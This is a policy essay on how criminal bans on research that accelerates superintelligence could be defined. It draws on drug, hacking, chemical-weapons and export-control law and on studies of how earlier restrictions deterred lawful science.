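The difference between enabling and contributing decided *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a drug case. Marcus Burrage sold heroin to a man who took it with several other drugs and died. Experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but they couldn't say that the man would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that contributing wasn't enough for the longer sentence that applies when death "results from" a drug. Prosecutors had to prove that the man would have survived without the heroin.

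The but-for test would acquit nearly every AI researcher, because nobody can prove that superintelligence would not have arrived without a particular paper. One of Scher's examples of restricted research is work that "contributes to AI capabilities". This is the broader test of mere contribution, which would convict nearly every AI researcher.

American export rules take a useful middle position. They control many items "specially designed" for a restricted use, a term that broadly covers items whose properties are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance the government wants to control. The definition excludes ordinary screws and bolts, as well as parts that match those already in uncontrolled products. A similar rule for AI research would cover the memory that keeps a research agent on task for a week but exempt the student's bug fix.

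Courts also consider how many other people's decisions separate the help from the harm. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult. The user had chosen to inject himself, so the supplier had not caused his death. Under *Jogee*, help can also become mere background by the time of the crime. A published training method reaches a dangerous system only after strangers choose to test it, scale it up and run it, so under ordinary principles most theorists would be too remote. The expert-body list removes that protection for anything it prohibits, so that nobody can escape by dividing a project among countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

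### Tools with lawful uses

Since 2008, section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, with a maximum sentence of two years. Security professionals objected because they break into their clients' systems with the same tools criminals use. Under prosecution guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the tool was developed mainly for crime and how widely people use it for legitimate work. The guidance makes prosecutions of honest professionals unlikely, but it isn't part of the Act.

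The way a service is run can help prove its purpose. In 2018 a court jailed an Essex man who ran a website where customers could pay to find out whether antivirus programs would detect their files. VirusTotal, a well-known free service, does almost the same thing with similar technology, but it shares the files with antivirus companies. The Essex site promised its customers that it wouldn't, which made its purpose obvious.

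The Act still has no general defence for people who probe systems without permission to report flaws. In December 2025, 35 years after Parliament passed the Act, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one, subject to safeguards. Researchers who fear a ban on accelerants have some reason to want the exemptions in the bill from the start, especially when the maximum sentence is life instead of two years.

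### Purpose and the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than section 3A, because its ban depends on what a chemical's owner intends to do with it. An ink factory can lawfully use thiodiglycol, for example, but the chemical counts as a chemical weapon if its owner intends to make mustard gas from it.

The treaty also has "schedules" of dangerous chemicals, but these mostly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may visit. The ban doesn't depend on them. When Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, no schedule included it, but it was already a chemical weapon because of what they used it for. Member countries added Novichoks to the schedules the following year. Under the British AI draft, by contrast, a research goal is an accelerant only once it is on the list.

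Defining a crime by purpose works better if a court can check the defendant's stated purpose, and the treaty's rule on quantities helps with that. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous scheduled chemicals for medical or pharmaceutical research without declaring it, but a tonne of nerve agent is far more than anyone needs to develop a drug. Computing power could provide similar evidence in AI cases. If a group says it is studying small image-recognition networks but has rented 10,000 chips, a court would have reason to doubt its account.

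The comparison does not hold for the largest laboratories. They have a lawful use for enormous amounts of computing, and the purpose they would give, making a better general model, may be what a ban is meant to stop.

### Should a ban list precursors?

People who want a ban disagree about whether the law needs to describe the steps towards superintelligence. The practical reason to list them is that if a law forbids only AI that could disempower humanity, a company's lawyers will argue that its system can't, and prosecutors will have no good answer until it's too late. A law that names specific abilities, methods or amounts of computing leaves less room for that argument. Campaigners may reasonably ask for a ban in general terms, but legislators need to know more specifically what it would forbid.

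The American ban on assault weapons from 1994 to 2004 named particular guns and also covered any semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine and at least two listed features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Owners and dealers could tell what was illegal by looking. But manufacturers soon sold nearly identical rifles without the bayonet mounts, and the ban never covered powerful hunting rifles. The list was clear, but it had too little to do with how dangerous a gun was.

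Those who distrust lists draw a different lesson from nuclear weapons. They argue that legal skill has had little to do with the success of controls on uranium and plutonium, which have worked because governments fear nuclear war and will enforce them with sanctions or even bombs. They expect that leaders equally afraid of superintelligence would forbid the known routes to it and any new ones.

Governments may treat one another that way, but courts shouldn't do the same to a scientist on trial. Nuclear controls also have a physical material to track, whereas a new AI method can spread before anybody has thought of listing it. OpenAI showed its first "reasoning" model, which works through problems at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, a group at Berkeley trained a model with similar scores on several tests for about $450, starting from a freely available one. So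 a criminal law probably needs a list, and the list has to describe methods by what they do, because a method can spread before its name is added. But such descriptions may not make clear which real projects the law covers.

### Eight projects under four rules

- Architecture search: a student writes a program that invents thousands of small neural networks for recognising images, tests them and learns which designs to try next.
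- AI feedback: a laboratory trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. People write the principles, and another model judges which of two answers follows them better.
- AlphaEvolve: Google DeepMind's coding agent proposes changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a part of the training code for its Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%.
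- Chip layout: software decides where to place blocks of circuitry on an AI chip, and engineers approve the layout before anyone manufactures it.
- Automated alignment research: agents devise and run experiments on supervising stronger models, as in Anthropic's April project.
- Benchmark: a nonprofit writes a set of AI research tasks, with automatic scoring, to measure how well AI systems do them.
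- Theoretical paper: a mathematician proves that a new optimisation method can train neural networks in fewer steps.
- Company agents: AI agents do most of the research for a laboratory's next model, and an employee approves each stage in advance.

The table assumes that British ministers have listed only automated AI research and that "greatly accelerate" in the American bill includes partial automation. The last column uses the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, has the same threshold, although Congress could approve a different definition proposed by the energy secretary, according to Congress Docket.

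| Project | British draft | American bill | Expert-body list | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Unclear: the student approved the "methods" but not the "designs" | Legal: it speeds up one step, not "the process" | Unrestricted: not for "general-purpose AI systems" | Not covered |
| AI feedback | Probably legal: people "specified" the principles and method | Depends on whether the model has a listed "capacity" | Probably unrestricted, unless it would "significantly increase model capabilities" | Covers a large model, not the method |
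| AlphaEvolve | Unclear: "to a substantial extent" | Unclear: "greatly accelerate" | Probably unrestricted: 1% doesn't "dramatically reduce" computing | Covers Gemini if large enough, not the speed-up |
| Chip layout | Probably legal: "approved by a natural person" | Legal: the software has no listed trait | Restricted: "more performant or more efficient AI chips" | Not covered |
| Automated alignment research | Probably a crime: no approval before "each material stage" | Illegal: the model can "automate" research | Unclear: "significantly increase model capabilities" | Covers a large model, not the research |
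| Benchmark | Probably legal, with some risk from "contribute to" | Legal to write, but testers may not "possess" the best models | Unrestricted: it improves no training method | Not covered |
| Theoretical paper | Legal: no AI system acts with "material autonomy" | Legal: a paper is not an AI system | Restricted if it would "dramatically reduce" computing | Not covered |
| Company agents | Probably legal: "approved by a natural person" | Illegal: approval makes no difference | Depends on what the agents are trying to improve | Covers a large model, not the research |

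The compute threshold is the clearest test, but only because it ignores the purpose of the research. The other three tests give conflicting results for most of the projects, sometimes completely so. For instance, the mathematician's work would be legal under both bills, but the expert-body list might prohibit its publication.

### Where single words decide the case

The student's architecture search shows how a ban can depend on details that have nothing to do with danger. Google researchers needed 800 chips and about four weeks for a well-known early version of such a search. By 2018 others could do it on one chip in less than a day, so it is now a reasonable project for a master's degree. The British draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". A program that adjusts its search as it learns from its results probably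 qualifies, while one that picks designs at random and keeps the best probably doesn't. Li and Talwalkar found in 2019 that random search did about as well as a leading method that learns. The student could therefore probably avoid prosecution by choosing the random program, and might get equally good networks.

A sensible court would acquit the student either way, since a slightly better image recogniser doesn't make superintelligence significantly more likely. But the court would need to read clause 6 as applying that test to each project, and the wording of clause 14 leaves open whether that reading is correct.

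AlphaEvolve is a harder case because its benefits look small or large depending on what a court measures. A 1% cut in Gemini's training time doesn't "greatly accelerate" anything. But DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimise this kind of code from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, and by that measure the acceleration is great. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so the system helped, very slightly, to train its own successors.

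DeepMind is based in London, so AlphaEvolve is a likely test of the British draft's territorial limits. The draft exempts work carried out wholly abroad, but it covers a project if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens in the United Kingdom. A project that researchers planned and directed from London would still be covered if they ran the experiments on rented computers in Iowa.

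The chip-layout case depends on the wording about approval. An engineer checks and approves the finished layout before the next stage, manufacturing, but by then the software has chosen among thousands of arrangements that nobody saw. If each round of that search is a material stage, the project is illegal. That reading would be absurd for a tool that chip designers have used for years, but the same reading would cover agents that redesign their own experiments over a weekend. A court that rejected it for chips would find it difficult to adopt it for agents.

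The case of the company agents will become more common. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, described how leading laboratories separately disclosed, in the same week of September, that AI was increasingly building its next version. Most supporters of a ban want to stop this activity, but the British draft permits it as long as somebody approves each stage. The student's harmless project therefore faces a greater legal risk than the laboratory's, because nobody approved each stage while the student's program ran overnight, whereas the laboratory has a compliance department to handle approvals.

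A laboratory could use the nonprofit's benchmark to train its models to be better researchers, because automatically scored tasks can serve as a training signal. The nonprofit would then have contributed in the plain sense of clause 22, and it could hardly deny that this "might" happen. Yet any regulator that wants to identify models able to automate research will need a benchmark like this.

The theoretical paper shows the limits of every rule based on expected effects. None of the four rules would reliably have caught *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and did most to make today's AI possible. Its larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. That is around four million times below the threshold in the table and more than 400 times below the point at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring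 training runs. No AI system acted with material autonomy in designing the transformer. The paper tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, so a reviewer applying Article VIII might have classed the work as application-specific, although the paper described plans to extend the transformer to images and sound.

A defender of the British draft could answer that it targets automated research, which is dangerous because it is fast and unsupervised, regardless of what any one paper achieves. This is a fair answer, and it makes the draft easier to apply to theorists. But it leaves out the slower route, in which people working without automation keep making superintelligence cheaper to build.

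### Safety research that also makes models better

Drafters could accept some odd results for image recognisers and chips. Safety research is a harder problem because the same experiment often makes a model both safer and more capable, and the people who fear superintelligence need that research most.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a version of it in 2017 for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. A method that let a small model replace one 100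 times its size would surely count under Article VIII as dramatically reducing the computing required, at least if a reviewer trusted users' preferences as the measure. So the expert body might have prohibited one of the most widely used safety techniques.

This overlap exists because a model that misunderstands what people want is both less safe and less useful, not because companies contrived it. Anthropic's April project has the same overlap, since a method for supervising stronger models is also a method for training them.

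Other safety work overlaps much less. A detector that warns when a model is lying may help the model's owners control it without making it better at chemistry. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) looked for this difference by comparing many models' scores on general ability tests with their scores on tests that researchers use to measure safety. Scores on many of the safety tests rose with general ability, but on others, such as tests of dangerous knowledge about weapons, more capable models tended to do worse. A reviewer could similarly ask whether a method improves a safety score among models of equal ability. That would distinguish a lie detector from human feedback fairly well after the experiment, but much less well when the reviewer has only a proposal.

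The British draft treats some safety research worse than ordinary AI work. Testers often train a model to hack as well as it can, because otherwise they might underestimate what a criminal could do with it. Clause 7 automatically counts activities "designed to produce a material improvement in an ASI precursor skill" as helping to develop superintelligence, and hacking is one of those skills. The testers would intend the improvement, and their good motive would be no defence. When a court considers recklessness, it must also disregard extra precautions "designed to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent" superintelligence, so working out how to contain such a system would not count in a laboratory's favour.

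ControlAI has a coherent reason for this, since a company could otherwise build superintelligence and call it a containment experiment. Scher and colleagues are also wary of exempting automated safety research. They argue that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use, and that relying on either is an "irresponsible gamble". But the agreement they propose would end only after a long record of success in making AI safe. Researchers will have to build that record, and much of their work will involve training models in new ways, presumably as "controlled" research.

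Several plans for slowing AI would require officials to routinely distinguish safety research from capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a pause that would stop dedicated capability research and give the freed computing to safety research. This would work only if officials could check that the computing was used for safety research. Another plan would reserve minimum shares of a company's computing, in one example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. If a fifth of the safety computing went to work that also improved the models, the share effectively used for capability research could double from 5% to 10%. Companies would have a strong incentive to choose safety projects of that kind.

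Requiring publication would make false labels easier to spot, because outside scientists could examine what a company had called safety research. It would also give every competitor the method, which is a benefit when the method is a lie detector but may defeat the purpose of the limit when it is something like human feedback.

No definition is likely to completely separate research that speeds up dangerous AI from ordinary science. A law could still treat them differently based on how much a project is expected to advance each, but a licensing body could make that judgement better than a jury.

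### Changes of wording that change the answers

Some of the odd results in the table come from careless drafting, and a few words would fix them. If clause 6 covered only research on general-purpose AI, the student's architecture search and the hospital's scan reader would clearly be legal. The ban would still cover DeepMind's project.

Adding "for the purpose of achieving" to clause 14 would protect the student too, but it might also protect DeepMind, whose team could say that it wanted a good coding agent and used Gemini's training code as one of several tests. A drafter who wants to punish big companies for side effects can't rely on purpose alone. The clause could instead require either that purpose or actual knowledge that the work would automate much of a general model's development. This would cover DeepMind if it had that knowledge, and still leave out the student.

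Adding the words "nominal or perfunctory" from clause 5 would change the result for the company agents if the employee approved proposals without reading them. It could also put the chip designers at risk, because no engineer can meaningfully review thousands of arrangements. Parliament would therefore have to exempt established design software or narrow the paragraph on hardware.

Replacing "contribute to" in clause 22 with "knowingly and substantially assist" would be the best amendment for the benchmark's developers. This would bring the clause close to existing law on accomplices. It would then cover a nonprofit that built a private set of tasks to help a laboratory train an illegal research agent, but not one that published its tasks for everyone.

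The American bill should instead let registered evaluators and safety researchers possess banned systems. The benchmark would then be usable, and a version of the April project could go ahead under supervision. The bill would also need to settle whether training a model to refuse removes a forbidden capacity, because anyone with a copy of the model can often undo such training cheaply. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar counted a system as superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant abilities, but Roll Call's description of precursors mentions only systems that "display" the listed traits. If refusal training is enough, companies could comply by training models to turn down requests for AI research, and others could then reverse that training. Otherwise, AI feedback offers no way to comply.

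A numerical threshold would help Article VIII less than it seems to. Suppose the technical body defined "dramatically" as cutting the computing needed to reach a fixed test score by more than half. The mathematician still wouldn't know whether her paper was restricted, because she can't tell from a proof about the number of training steps how the method performs on a real language model. A better rule might apply only once somebody has measured the improvement. Researchers would then have to stop and report a large gain, as American biologists must when a project unexpectedly produces a forbidden result. This rule would let some dangerous ideas become public before anyone had tested them, but it would punish researchers only for ignoring a gain they knew about.

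### How to find out whether the line holds

Arguments about vague wording tend to stay unresolved because each side picks examples that suit it. A government could learn more by testing a draft law before passing it. It could describe a few hundred real projects as they looked at the proposal stage, some routine and some that later proved important, and ask separate panels of lawyers and AI researchers to apply the draft to each. The panels wouldn't know each other's answers or how the projects turned out.

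The first thing to measure would be how often the panels agree, after allowing for luck. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which is:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. AI researchers have already run a similar experiment on themselves. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent nearly 900 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers at random, they will agree 62.5% of the time, so kappa is:

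(0.77 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.39

One committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. That may be tolerable for a conference, where a rejected paper can be submitted elsewhere, but it would be unacceptable when deciding who goes to prison. Judging whether a paper fits a legal description could be easier than judging whether it is good. But "significantly more likely" and "dramatically reduce" both require experts to predict how important a piece of research will be, which is close to what the committees were trying to judge.

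The government would also need to check whether the projects the panels picked out were the ones that later made AI much more capable. Panels could agree perfectly when applying a rule about a feature that has little to do with danger, such as a rifle's bayonet mount. The sample should include the transformer paper with its title and authors' names removed, though most AI researchers would recognise it anyway. Older and less famous advances would make a fairer test.

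If the panels agreed on nearly every case and caught most of the important advances, opponents could no longer say that nobody can define an accelerant. Agreement only on automated research by large companies would support a narrow ban. If the panels disagreed even about that, supporters would do better to propose licensing instead. Nobody seems to have run such a test on any of these proposals, although it would cost far less than a single criminal trial.

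## How far past restrictions deterred lawful research

The best evidence on how many scientists would abandon lawful work to avoid coming close to breaking a new law comes from earlier restrictions, mostly American and mostly in biology. After several of these, researchers compared the affected scientists or fields with similar ones that the rules didn't cover. Testing a draft law on panels of lawyers and researchers would show whether people read its definitions the same way, but not how many scientists it would deter from lawful work.

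These studies rarely separate a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful research out of fear, from other causes of a fall in output. After a new rule, some research stops because the government wanted it to stop, some because it has become too expensive, and some because a funder has withdrawn.

### Stem cells: a fall and a recovery

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The government would pay for work on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still do both with private or state money, and the policy carried no criminal penalties.

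Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited 16 important early papers on these cells. They compared the American share of this work with the American share of papers citing 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. In simplified form, they estimated:

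relative output = (growth in American papers ÷ growth in foreign papers, for stem cells) ÷ (the same ratio for RNA interference)

Suppose the number of American stem-cell papers grew by 20% while the number of foreign ones doubled, and papers on RNA interference grew at the same rate everywhere. American stem-cell output would have grown, but it would be 40% lower than if it had kept pace with foreign output (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6).

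By this measure, American output was 51% behind in 2001, 59% behind in 2002 and 2003, and 29% behind from 2004 to 2007. For 2007 taken alone, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Unlike other institutions, the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003. One of them, Harvard, had raised about $50 million from donors for its stem-cell institute by 2006. Americans kept publishing with foreign partners, and these joint papers fell behind only in 2001.

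The recovery was expensive because scientists had to keep privately funded work physically separate from anything the government paid for. In *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist that he was "limiting my effort in this field", partly because it took time and resources from other work.

The policy does not easily explain the 2001 figure, since most papers published that year came from work done before August. Furman and colleagues attribute the figure to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which is plausible, but papers usually lag behind research by longer than that. They also compared embryonic stem cells with adult and animal stem cells, and found a significant gap only in 2002 and 2003. If scientists had switched to adult and animal cells, the gap should have been larger. Either the policy also harmed adult and animal stem-cell research,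 perhaps because the same laboratories did both, or American stem-cell science was falling behind for some other reason.

### Dangerous germs: more papers at a higher price

The laws that followed the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001 were much harsher. Possessing a dangerous germ without a peaceful purpose was punishable by up to ten years in prison. Laboratories that used germs on an official list had to register, accept inspections and put their staff through government background checks. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

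Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that was not on the list. The number of papers a year on the listed germs rose markedly because the government was spending far more on defence against biological attack, but the number of papers per million dollars fell. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) gives the averages before and after 2002. The last two columns are calculated from those averages.

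| Germ | Papers per $1 million, before | After | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | n/a |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told *The Scientist* that the cost of research had risen by "maybe a factor of 5 for anthrax" and 2 for Ebola (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Those figures aren't adjusted for the rise in the cost of *Klebsiella* research, which the laws can't explain. Even the last column probably overstates the effect of the laws. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also grew quickly, and a new grant takes years to produce papers. The laws very likely made research more expensive,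 but nobody knows by how much.

The study contains one hint of a true chilling effect. American anthrax researchers published less with foreign colleagues, and the decline was in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which the laws should have affected least. Ebola researchers, however, collaborated more with foreigners than before. New scientists entered both fields but many soon left, a pattern that did not occur in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been students who changed subject after their degrees.

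Surveys help explain why researchers found the work harder. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers using listed germs said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. In a later survey, 93% agreed that the government should regulate these germs, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

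Scientists had some reason to fear prosecution. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported that vials were missing from his laboratory. He received two years in prison, although the jury convicted him mainly over research contracts and an unlicensed export. After the first prosecutions, *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* in Popular Science described a "note of fear" in the voices of prominent American bioscientists.

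### The China Initiative: effects far beyond the accused

The most relevant evidence on fear of prosecution comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to early 2022. It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen, often for failing to declare Chinese connections on grant applications. Most of the cases failed, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, was arrested in January 2021 and lost his laboratory. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, began its own investigations in 2018.

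Ordinary collaboration with Chinese scientists remained legal throughout, so anyone who gave it up out of fear gave up lawful work. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured part of the loss. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with collaborators in China published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group's record, and citations to their work fell by about 10%.

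By July 2021 the known NIH cases involved 214 scientists. Even if the study's sample included all of them, they would make up only 0.6% of its scientists with Chinese connections, so investigations of a few people could hardly explain the whole decline. The effect was also no different at universities whose investigations had been reported in the press. Several of the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start new projects with China, and some had changed topic as a result. Projects that were never started would reduce publications only later, so the study may understate the long-run loss.

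The two groups were not very alike, however, since scientists with Chinese connections published about twice as many papers a year as the others before the investigations. Jia and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match, but the pandemic also disrupted work with China more than work with most countries. The decline they found began in 2019, before the pandemic, which supports their explanation but doesn't show how much of the later decline the investigations caused. Citations may have fallen because the scientists did less important work or because colleagues became less willing to cite them.

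For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid of conducting research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. The most common reason, given by 84% of those avoiding grants, was fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures.

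The respondents were volunteers, which Xie and colleagues warn probably exaggerated the results. Many were also reacting to racism, since 83% had experienced insults outside work in the past year. Still, other surveys produced similar answers, and general hostility can't easily explain a fear as specific as making mistakes on forms.

### Lost funding and people who left

Scientists may also lose grants because funders have become nervous. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked with colleagues from other foreign countries but not China. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal money a year than expected from the comparison group.

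Grant records alone don't show whether these scientists applied less often or funders rejected them more often. An experiment suggests that rejection was at least part of the reason. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except for the foreign partner's location. Both groups were less likely to support a proposal, and more likely to attach conditions, when the partner was in China rather than Germany.

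Many scientists adapted by changing topic. Chen, for instance, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Among scientists who changed topic, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in federal funding between the groups. But changing topic did not protect the funding of scientists of Asian descent, younger scientists or people in the most sensitive fields. A scientist who switches successfully may also have abandoned the more valuable project, which a count of grants would not show.

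Some scientists stopped publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese connections were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. According to Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China.

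Not all of that increase was due to the Initiative. By 2018, returns to China were already three to five times their 2005–2010 level, as Chinese universities offered better jobs. The artificial intelligence researcher Song-Chun Zhu announced in 2019 that he would leave Los Angeles, and he now heads an institute at Peking University. He could have had several reasons for moving. Although 61% of the scientists whom Xie and colleagues surveyed had thought about leaving, only a small proportion of Chinese-American scientists have returned to China.

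A fall in the share of papers with a foreign co-author can look like withdrawal even when scientists are collaborating more. Figures in *The Securitization of Science* (2026) imply that this share fell from 23% to 18% of Chinese papers between 2018 and 2025. The number of such papers rose over the same period, from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell because China's purely domestic output grew even faster.

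### Intrusion software: a definition repaired after complaints

The clearest case of an overbroad definition comes from computer security. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 they decided to control tools for "intrusion software", hoping to stop companies from selling spyware such as FinFisher to repressive governments.

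The controls defined intrusion software as software that avoids a device's monitoring or defeats its defences, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They exempted the intrusion software itself but covered products for creating, operating or delivering it, as well as the "technology", or technical information, needed to develop it.

The control on technology caused most of the trouble. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they often prove it by writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program follow their instructions. An exploit that gets past the program's defences fits the definition of intrusion software, and an explanation of how to write one could count as technology for developing such software. A researcher in Boston might therefore need an export licence before telling a software company in Berlin how criminals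 could break into its product.

Just Security, a law and policy site, warned early on that the wording might chill security companies and add to their legal costs. European countries started applying it at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a proposed American version and asked for comments. According to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), it received a flood of comments, and many people predicted that the rule would deter the "white hat" researchers who find flaws so that companies can fix them. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* adds that makers of security software thought the definition covered their own products, which also alter how other programs run. University researchers feared that the rule would cover confidential exchanges with companies, because only published work was exempt.

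Most of these comments were predictions by people with a commercial or professional interest, and no one seems to have measured how much research stopped. But the controls did deter at least one company, Hewlett-Packard, which pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because its lawyers were unsure how Japan would apply them. The contest paid people to reveal flaws in phones so that manufacturers could fix them.

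The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the agreement. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to report flaws ("vulnerability disclosure") or deal with attacks ("cyber incident response"). They also replaced the control on software for "operation" of intrusion software with a narrower one on software for its "command and control". The security specialist Katie Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers reporting flaws would no longer have to worry about needing a licence.

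Revising the wording took four years, and the American rule that uses the new version did not take effect until 2022. As Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* notes, the rule is still so complicated that the Commerce Department has published a long FAQ. But the drafters could address the main complaint, because security researchers could name two useful activities that the drafters had never wanted to restrict.

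The drafters of a law on accelerants could do something similar for research on small, specialised models or for testing what a model can do. They couldn't do it for a large laboratory's general research, because the useful work and the work they fear are often the same. The British draft would also benefit if ministers published each proposed accelerant and invited comments before creating a crime. The Commerce Department did this for a rule that only required licences, and the process exposed the problem.

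### Institutions that go further than the law

A scientist who is willing to take a legal risk may still need permission from a university, a publisher or a conference. In March 2026, the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS announced in that year's handbook that they could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to an official search tool that covered far more restrictions than the law required the conference to follow.

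The organisers reversed the policy, which the law had never required, within four days. NeurIPS apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation that runs the conference and its lawyers. But The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that an influential Chinese scientific association had already decided not to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work, and that it kept to this decision after the apology. The policy therefore left Chinese scientists with a reason to publish elsewhere even after it was withdrawn.

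There is less evidence about individual AI researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that legal uncertainty had interfered with its authors' own testing of AI systems. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter that year asking companies to protect outside testers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that the Justice Department gives people who look for flaws in ordinary software safeguards that AI testers lack. These sources show that researchers are worried, but not how many projects they have dropped.

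Security researchers have faced legal threats for longer. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey of researchers and journalists in which half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat over their work. People who had been threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the true proportion could be lower.

An official explanation can sometimes reduce legal uncertainty without changing the law. The US Copyright Office has confirmed that common ways of testing AI do not break the ban on getting around digital locks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Testers can still get into legal trouble under other rules.

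### Which rules deter more

With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of a rule's wording from the effects of other events at the time, but the cases do rule out some simple theories.

Clear rules can still do a lot of damage. Bush's stem-cell policy was very clear, because a cell line either existed on the date of the announcement or did not, yet American research still fell far behind. The clarity did help universities with enough money adapt, since they knew exactly which work to move into a separate laboratory. A scientist afraid of making an innocent mistake on a disclosure form can avoid that risk only by no longer applying.

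The maximum penalty is also a poor predictor of how much a restriction deters lawful research. The stem-cell policy had no criminal penalty, while research on anthrax grew under laws that carried prison terms. Scientists seem to respond at least as much to the risk of being wrongly accused and to the harm an investigation would do them before any trial. That should worry supporters of ControlAI's draft, which lets ministers order work to stop without going to court. The draft's life sentence is also far harsher than any penalty in these studies, so its deterrent effect could be larger than any they found.

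Advance approval seems to bother scientists less when they need it only occasionally. In the survey in which 93% of researchers supported regulating dangerous germs, they rated the background check, which lets a person work for years after passing it, as the most effective part of the rules. Needing an export licence for each exchange would have been much worse for security researchers, who may need to warn a foreign company within hours. This is another reason to license whole AI research programmes instead of single experiments. However, researchers approved to use dangerous germs still complained about paperwork and slow transfers.

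The burden also falls unevenly. Leading universities could raise private money for stem cell research, and senior scientists could protect their grants by changing topic, while younger ones could not. A government that restricted AI research could pay universities' compliance costs. The American government could have done the same for biologists, who paid for security upgrades out of their research grants.

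### From laboratories to AI

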